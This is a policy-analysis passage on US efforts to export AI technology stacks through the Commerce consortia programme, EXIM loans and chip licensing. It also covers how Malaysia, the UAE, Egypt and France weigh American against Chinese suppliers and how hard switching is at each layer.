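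Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among them, and explains that selection is not an export contract. Commerce opened applications for on-demand groups on 30 November. These groups can receive the same kinds of support as the 33 consortia, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report on Commerce's announcement.

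Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the groups. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, reports that its package combines Salesforce's cloud system and data tools with AI agents that can run on Salesforce's models or other companies'. The company says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology, so a sale to a new government could be a result of the programme or one Salesforce would have made anyway.

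The closest thing to a sale is an agreement Trump announced in Manila in November. According to Tulsa Today's *Historic Economic Deals In Asia* (2026), which reproduces a White House list of deals, the United States and the Philippines agreed to work together on supplying American technology for the Philippine government's cloud through the programme. The list doesn't give the agreement's price or supplier. It also includes a $37 million Philippine defence contract for AI-supported services and a $63 million plan to modernise the defence ministry's cloud, but doesn't connect either to the programme.

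### Loans from the Export-Import Bank

Many foreign buyers need credit as well as a good product. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the US government's export lender, can lend to them directly, guarantee a private bank's loan or insure the exporter against non-payment. Suppose a telecom company in Kenya wants to borrow $100 million for American servers, and a private bank asks for 9% interest because it fears a default. If an EXIM guarantee brought the rate down to 6%, the company would save $3 million in the first year. That could decide which supplier it chooses if a Chinese competitor is offering cheap state-backed credit.

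EXIM's board approved an initiative for AI exports on 21 May 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push* (2026). The initiative, now called ExportSI, offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. Exporters can replace detailed certificates of where their products' contents come from with a simpler statement. For technologies that Commerce has designated, EXIM will also count some foreign content when deciding how much to finance. In EXIM's example, this adds more than $80 million, or about a third, to the support available.

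The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports with billions* reports that the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity. That figure is a legal limit. The bank approved far less, $8.7 billion across all industries, in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). Mining made up 40.3% of the bank's total exposure in fiscal 2026.

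EXIM's legal authority also runs out on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Critics argue that the bank distorts private markets, puts taxpayers' money at risk and subsidises large companies, according to The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). Federal law requires at least 20% of the bank's portfolio to go to AI and nine other strategic sectors, but that does little for AI exporters if the bank can't make new loans.

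### Chips for Qatar and supply chains with allies

The largest recent agreement on American AI hardware fell outside the options offered by the exports programme. On 23 November, Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Commerce values the potential exports at tens of billions of dollars.

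That is six times the national allocation of about 50,000 H100s in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, excluding any chips that approved cloud companies could have added. Many of Qatar's chips will probably also be faster than the H100.

The agreement sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Washington will have authority over the companies that run up to two-thirds of the chips, but its control over the chips that go to QAI will depend more on the licence terms and on Qatar's need for future supplies. The figures are upper limits on what Commerce will permit, so Qatar may buy fewer chips.

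The State Department works on the supply side through Pax Silica, a set of economic security agreements with allies such as Japan and South Korea. The agreements are meant to make the AI supply chain more secure, from minerals and energy to chips. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's approach, treats Pax Silica and the exports programme as complementary. Pax Silica could help an American group obtain parts that don't come from China, but the group would still need to find a customer.

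### The administration's case

William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of international trade, made the basic argument when he announced the call for proposals: "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export our AI" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). When applications opened, the International Trade Administration quoted him as wanting the next generation of global AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values". He also expected the programme to support well-paid American jobs.

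CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), comments from a Washington security think tank, makes a more specific case for the programme, which it calls "ambitious and essential". It points out that Alibaba and Huawei already market "AI in a box", a package of chips, cloud services and trained models for customers with little technical expertise. A small ministry may prefer a single supplier responsible for the whole package over five excellent American companies with separate contracts. In that case, a consortium gives it something the American market did not already offer.

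The argument about leadership is harder to test. Exports can earn money for American companies and give them influence over customers, but Ding's research on great powers is about how countries use a technology at home. The argument about values also depends on the buyer, since a police force can use an American package for surveillance just as it could a Chinese one, unless the contract or licence forbids it.

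### Would companies have made the sales anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil fear that the AI Exports Program will mostly take credit for sales that American companies would have made anyway. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, a Just Security article written before the first applications were due, they say the programme lacks a test of "additionality", meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. The first project that officials marketed as part of the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American suppliers were already well established.

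They trace the problem to how Commerce chooses packages. Commerce asks companies to propose their own target markets and doesn't publish a list of priority countries. It judges each proposal by the "national interest", which it explains through four broad factors but does not define. Companies will suggest markets where they expect to make money, which are often where they need the least help.

The programme could even put some buyers off. Many governments want American technology without appearing to depend on Washington, and a package with the US government's name on it makes that harder. Winter-Levy and Tawil give the example of France's national health data service, which moved from Microsoft's cloud to a French supplier after years of controversy over possible American access to the data. That controversy arose even though Microsoft had no federal programme behind it.

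They propose several changes:

- Commerce should name priority markets, choosing large, strategically important countries that might otherwise become dependent on Chinese suppliers.
- Companies should identify the specific obstacle that is blocking a deal and explain how federal help would remove it.
- Commerce should give pre-set groups clearer direction or concentrate on on-demand ones.
- In the few cases where the government starts a deal itself, officials should turn the foreign partner's needs into a clear request for bids and let the partner choose among the American companies that respond.

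Commerce opened the on-demand route after the article appeared, but it had announced the plan before then, in March. On-demand groups have a real buyer in mind, so officials can at least ask what that buyer would do without American help. The Philippine agreement also fits the critics' advice better than the Korean project, because China is competing hard for customers in Southeast Asia.

They acknowledge that their advice has a drawback. Deals that need government support are more likely to be bad business, because private lenders and suppliers may have had good reasons to avoid them. Commerce changes little if it supports only safe deals, but supporting only difficult ones could leave EXIM with unpaid loans and a half-empty data centre.

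### A trusted market shared with allies

Rhodium Group thinks no Western country alone can match the size of China's home market and production, so the United States and its allies should create a shared market large enough for their companies to compete. They would agree on which suppliers they trust and would keep the others out of critical networks, high-risk connected devices and clouds that serve critical sectors. They would also open their public purchasing to one another's companies.

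Under Commerce's programme, a Japanese or Korean company can join a package, but it can't normally be the largest hardware supplier outside its own country. In Rhodium's plan, countries would specialise in what they do best and accept some dependence on each other. Systems would also work with several suppliers' products, so a buyer could replace one part without replacing everything. That addresses governments' fear of lock-in better than a complete American package does.

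The plan works through rules about what allied countries may buy, so it would do less to influence ministries in countries that don't adopt those rules. Rhodium proposes offering development finance to poorer countries, where a Chinese supplier may still be cheaper. It also expects Beijing to retaliate by restricting minerals and other inputs, and proposes joint tariffs that would take effect automatically if Beijing did so. The United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea would be slow to agree on all this, and Rhodium admits that trade disputes leave little room for such an agreement now.

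The two approaches are compatible. Commerce could keep its menu and let allied companies lead more of the packages. This would weaken the programme as a way of creating American jobs, but it might produce better offers in networking and robotics, where American companies are weaker. The United States hardly needs the help in business software sold as an online service, where Rhodium counts 37 American suppliers with annual revenue above $1 billion and no Chinese ones.

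### What would show that a buyer changed its mind?

The U.S. Department of Commerce usually counts the value of deals it has supported. Its *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reports $383 billion since January 2025, more than five times the total for the same part of the Biden administration. The total covers all industries, and a large aircraft order counts in full even if the department's support made no difference to the sale.

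A similar total for AI would have the same weakness. Suppose the 33 groups sign deals worth $10 billion but, judging by the sales of comparable companies, would have signed $8 billion anyway. The programme's contribution would then be $2 billion, and even that could overstate its effect on competition with China. If a ministry chooses Microsoft over Google because Microsoft is on the menu, it would have bought from an American company anyway.

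The best evidence of whether the programme works would come from individual purchases. Commerce could record which suppliers the buyer shortlisted, what Huawei or Alibaba offered, and what stood in the way before American officials became involved. If a Chinese bid had better financing and the buyer switched after EXIM offered a loan, that would be strong evidence for the programme. An announcement that a longtime Microsoft customer has bought more from Microsoft would be very weak evidence.

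Researchers could also compare the 33 successful applications with the other 45, but Commerce presumably chose the stronger proposals, so the selected groups would probably sell more even without help. Comparing groups that narrowly succeeded or failed would be more informative, but Commerce doesn't give proposals a numerical score that would identify them.

EXIM's history offers a better test of public finance. For most of 2015 to 2019, the bank had too few board members to approve large deals. The National cites a Stanford study that found the global sales of companies that relied on EXIM fell by 18% over those years, mainly because they exported less. This suggests that private lenders did not fully replace the bank. It is reasonable evidence that export loans can create sales, but Microsoft can raise money far more easily than most exporters, and the study does not cover diplomatic introductions.

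### Selling and restricting at the same time

Commerce announced the 33 groups the same day the Bureau of Industry and Security released its remote-access rule, which also introduced a licence requirement for chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil name Southeast Asia and Latin America as contested markets.

Because American companies are exempt from the country licence, a Malaysian bank can avoid it by renting machines from Microsoft, but not by buying its own. The rule therefore favours sales that leave the buyer most dependent on an American company, although many governments are asking for more control. Priority licence reviews may shorten the delay for selected groups, but the buyer still can't be sure the licence will be granted.

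BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, saying it may consider import restrictions on their goods, extra licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. A government could buy an American package in good faith and later face penalties because of another company's smuggling. Since the June order that took Fable offline, it also has to consider that Washington may interrupt access to the model in the package.

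In another contradiction, Trump vowed in November not to let American companies build data centres abroad, although the Qatar agreement allows up to 200,000 chips for such data centres. By early December, two federal agencies were considering subsidies for American companies to build data centres in El Salvador, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Eyes Aid for Data Centers in El Salvador and Turkey* (2026). *Trump administration begins backtracking on no data centers abroad pledge* (Knox, 2026) reports that the administration was already moving to reverse the president's position.

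According to an article in Lawfare, these swings have a deeper cause than Trump's inconsistency. Export controls take revenue from the companies that the United States relies on for its technological lead, which makes it politically hard for governments to keep the controls strict. This explains the changes in policy towards China well, but it explains the pledge on data centres less well, since the pledge would have hurt American companies in friendly countries too.

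Licensing can also help a sale. In Qatar, Commerce used its power over chip approvals to obtain security terms, and the buyer learned in advance how many chips it could expect. Commerce could offer other customers similar certainty by deciding on the licence and the package together. A government negotiating over 100,000 chips can get such an arrangement more easily than a bank in Jakarta that wants 500.

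## How do other countries choose between American and Chinese AI?

Few governments buy everything from one side. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has committed to American suppliers for its data centres, yet one of its best-known models is built on Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026 Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei chips for a national project, although the United States was its largest foreign investor. Buyers can reverse some of these choices within days, but others may commit them for years.

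### What is "sovereign AI"?

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for AI that their own country can control, but they differ on which parts they need to control. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and divides it into control over data, computing power, models and norms.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* indexes projects that a government backs with substantial public money and links to national strategic interests. By mid-2026 the index included 184 projects in 67 countries. About 63% disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involved an American company, so American companies took part in roughly half of all the projects. Nvidia supplied 45% of the infrastructure projects. Each project counts equally in these figures, whether it is a small research cluster or a national data centre.

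American companies also supply most of the models that governments adapt. Of the 25 projects that named a base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen now appears in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

About 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch. All of these models are far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for their purpose. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss public model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

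### What do buyers weigh?

Chinese suppliers have their clearest price advantage in models, because anyone can download Qwen for free. Nvidia's chips perform much better than Huawei's, and this is where American suppliers have their clearest performance advantage.

Language is a reason to adapt a model, but not necessarily to prefer an American or a Chinese one. The Malaysian company YTL AI Labs trained one of Nvidia's open Nemotron models further on local data. It reported a 23% improvement on a test of knowledge in Malay, according to Malay Mail's *YTL AI Labs teams up with Nvidia to launch Ilmu‑Nemo‑30B* (2026). The company could have adapted Qwen, a Chinese open model, in the same way.

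Many governments also worry about which countries' laws apply to their data. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) finds growing concern about the US CLOUD Act even among American allies. In November 2025, a Canadian government paper warned that another country's legal claims could put data stored in Canada at risk.

The June order that took Anthropic's Fable offline made the risk of a cut-off more concrete. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that customers who reached the model through big cloud platforms lost it at the same time as everyone else. Keeping a second model ready would therefore have helped them, but using a second American host for Fable would not.

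Public opinion does not strongly favor either country. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. The question was about regulation, so the answers are weak evidence of whose products people would use.

### Four buyers

| Buyer | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Models |
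|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Mostly American; Huawei under consideration for the national AI cloud | American, Chinese and local companies | Local models, including one based on Nvidia's; DeepSeek in a private project |
| UAE | American | G42 and American companies | American models; a local one based on Qwen |
| Egypt | Huawei and American suppliers competing for a government data centre | The same competition | A project based on Qwen |
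| France and the EU | American | Mostly American clouds, with some European ones | Mistral and other European models; American models |

#### Malaysia

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. This was more than a third of all the investment it approved. By November it had 55 data centres operating and had approved 62 more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*.

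Much of the demand for Malaysia's data centres comes from China. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with most of the data centres. At least some of this capacity is ordinary processors that American AI chip controls don't cover. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet know how many Chinese customers the data centres have, because operators never had to report them.

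When Washington added licence requirements in November, Malaysia chose to comply. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators unwilling to follow the American rules should not do business in the country. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the restrictions would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst-case scenario, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Analysts at another bank, Kenanga, expect demand to shift towards American customers.

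Malaysia's government has been less willing to follow Washington on its own AI cloud, a RM2 billion (US$486 million) project to keep state and personal data out of reach of foreign laws. In September, it was seriously considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for the project, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Choosing them would have been the first known case of a foreign government picking Chinese AI chips over American ones. American officials had warned that using these chips anywhere could violate US export rules.

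On 18 November, the US offered US$50 million towards Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud, about a tenth of its cost. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reports that Malaysia will still choose the design and suppliers, so the offer doesn't by itself exclude Huawei.

Malaysia had already backed away from Huawei once. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office later withdrew her remarks about Huawei, according to Fortune (2025). The trade ministry then described the system as a private project with no government support. The companies involved had planned to install 3,000 Huawei chips by 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification*.

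#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE gave up Chinese hardware to get American chips. G42, its main AI company, promised to divest from Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale to G42 of the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The UAE also agreed to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American AI infrastructure.

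The first chips had arrived by May 2026. That month, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026).

In July BIS let the UAE government, G42 and G42's cloud company, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence. Under the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the two companies must apply to BIS to keep this status if they have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS didn't explain whether they would need American owners, an American headquarters or only an American legal entity.

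Becoming an American company could damage G42's business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa computing power that they can use without giving up legal control. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) explains that this offer would be much less convincing if American authorities could demand G42's data. Emirati officials have nevertheless indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

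Other countries could find it hard to copy the UAE's bargain. The UAE fought alongside the United States against Iran, has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in America, and owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its national security adviser, who controls G42, also helped arrange a $500 million investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Public evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed to the bargain.

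An alliance with the United States also brings risks that a chip agreement doesn't cover. In March, strikes during the Iran war damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of them, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

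#### Egypt

Egypt's first project listed in CNAS's index began in the first half of 2026. Egypt has used Qwen as a base model, which gave it a capable starting point without a licence fee or American approval. Huawei is now competing to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government. The Business Times reports that the Trump administration responded by working on a rival bid.

Egypt's choice of data centre would be a larger commitment than its choice of model. It could run Qwen on American or Chinese chips, but a Huawei system would also need Huawei's software, parts and engineers.

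A country that signs an early contract with Huawei can still attract American companies, as Kenya did. In 2019 Kenya agreed to a data-centre and smart-city project with Huawei worth 17.5 billion shillings, then about $170 million. By 2024 it was one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data-centre operators, and the American operators accounted for more of the investment. According to CSET, the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has also offered Kenya and several other countries models that run on local machines.

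#### France and the European Union

France wants more control than either superpower's suppliers offer, but it still buys American chips. In 2024, for example, its national supercomputer Adastra gained a €25 million AI section, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with 112 AMD chips. France's leading model developer, Mistral, runs its own data centres but increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

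The EU is trying to pool its members' resources. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU, and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Together that is about $35 billion, or 5% of what five American technology companies may spend in 2026.

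The gigafactories could give European companies more control over who uses the computers and which law applies. They will do little to reduce the EU's dependence on Nvidia unless buyers also find other chips. President Macron has called for a European preference in public purchasing, which would help suppliers such as Mistral but could raise costs for hospitals and ministries if the European products are weaker.

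### Do early choices lock countries in?

Lock-in is much stronger in some layers than in others. The times below are rough judgements for a large public organisation.

| Layer | What a change requires | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind a standard interface | Connect to the new model, adjust instructions, test the results | Days to weeks |
| Locally adapted open-weight model | Repeat the training on a new base, then test it | Weeks to months |
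| Cloud service | Move the data, replace software that works only with the old provider, retrain staff | Months to years |
| Chips | Buy new machines and adapt the software that runs on them | Often years |

Earlier versions of SEA-LION, Singapore's national AI project, used American base models, but the project has since moved to Qwen, a Chinese model. It could reuse its Southeast Asian training data. A hospital that uses a model through a common API can switch even faster, although it has to check that the new model doesn't omit allergies or invent diagnoses.

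Cloud customers rarely switch providers. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% did so each year, and blamed technical barriers and fees charged for moving data out. Some who stayed were presumably satisfied, so the figure doesn't measure how many felt trapped. Governments can make switching easier. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for it.

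DeepSeek's experience suggests that changing chips is harder than changing models. According to The Diplomat (2025), DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed and went back to Nvidia, using Huawei's chips mainly for inference. Weaknesses in Huawei's chips may have caused some of the difficulty, but government ministries would probably struggle to switch too, since few have engineers as good as DeepSeek's.

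The removal of Huawei's telecoms equipment is the best-documented example of countries replacing a Chinese supplier. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected its restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. US regulators estimated in 2022 that small operators needed $4.98 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had provided $1.9 billion, and did not cover the rest until December 2024.

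These cases show that a government can reverse an early choice, but that doing so is slow and expensive. Replacing AI chips would probably be easier than these cases suggest. Telecoms equipment sits on thousands of masts and can last for more than a decade, whereas AI chips sit in a few buildings and become outdated much sooner. For example, if a government spends $100 million on chips that it expects to use for five years, and their value falls evenly, replacing them after two years wastes $60 million, but replacing them after five wastes nothing.

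The comparison with mobile networks could also understate how hard it is to switch AI suppliers. A mobile network carries data, while an AI cloud may also store a ministry's records and run the software its staff use to make decisions. Chatham House warns that dependence can build up unnoticed as an organisation adopts one supplier's interfaces, data formats and training. Even if a country replaces its chips on schedule, its staff may know how to use only one supplier's software.

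### Can a country keep mixing suppliers?

The consultancy BCG argues that the American and Chinese stacks are becoming incompatible and that other countries may soon have to choose between them. The claim seems wrong so far for models, because many American hosts offer Chinese ones. It is more plausible for hardware, because software written for Nvidia's chips often needs changes to run on Huawei's.

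Chatham House describes hedging, or deliberately combining suppliers from several countries, as a realistic strategy for technically strong states such as Singapore and Japan. Open-weight models make hedging easier. But a government that hedges needs engineers who can make the different suppliers' products work together, and it may make both Washington and Beijing suspicious.

Malaysia and Egypt provide some evidence that hedging gives buyers bargaining power. The United States offered Malaysia money two months after the reports about Huawei, and prepared a bid in Egypt in response to Huawei's. The offer to Malaysia may not have been a response to Huawei, since the United States was offering AI deals across Southeast Asia that month. A threat to buy from Huawei is also credible only if Huawei has enough chips to sell.

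The UAE, however, got its chips by promising not to hedge between American and Chinese hardware. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but the national AI company, Humain, promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and in November 2025 it won approval for as many American chips as the UAE's G42. The US has since treated Saudi Arabia less favourably than the UAE. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, attributes the difference mainly to defence ties and export-control compliance, and sees no clear sign that links to China explain it.

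Washington's conditions on chip exports to the Gulf have focused on who owns and uses the hardware, and they have not stopped the UAE from building on the Chinese model Qwen. A country can therefore probably keep combining Chinese models with American chips for now, but a company that also installs Huawei chips in its data centres could endanger its supply of American ones.

Diplomatic pressure may make even this harder. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter telling countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The wording could also cover a purely European or Asian project,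 so it might discourage allies from building alternatives that don't involve China.

Buyers can decide on different layers of AI, such as chips and models, at different times. For example, a ministry can sign a five-year contract for American chips and still require its applications to work with at least two models. Supporting a second model costs more than relying on one supplier, and that model may be worse.
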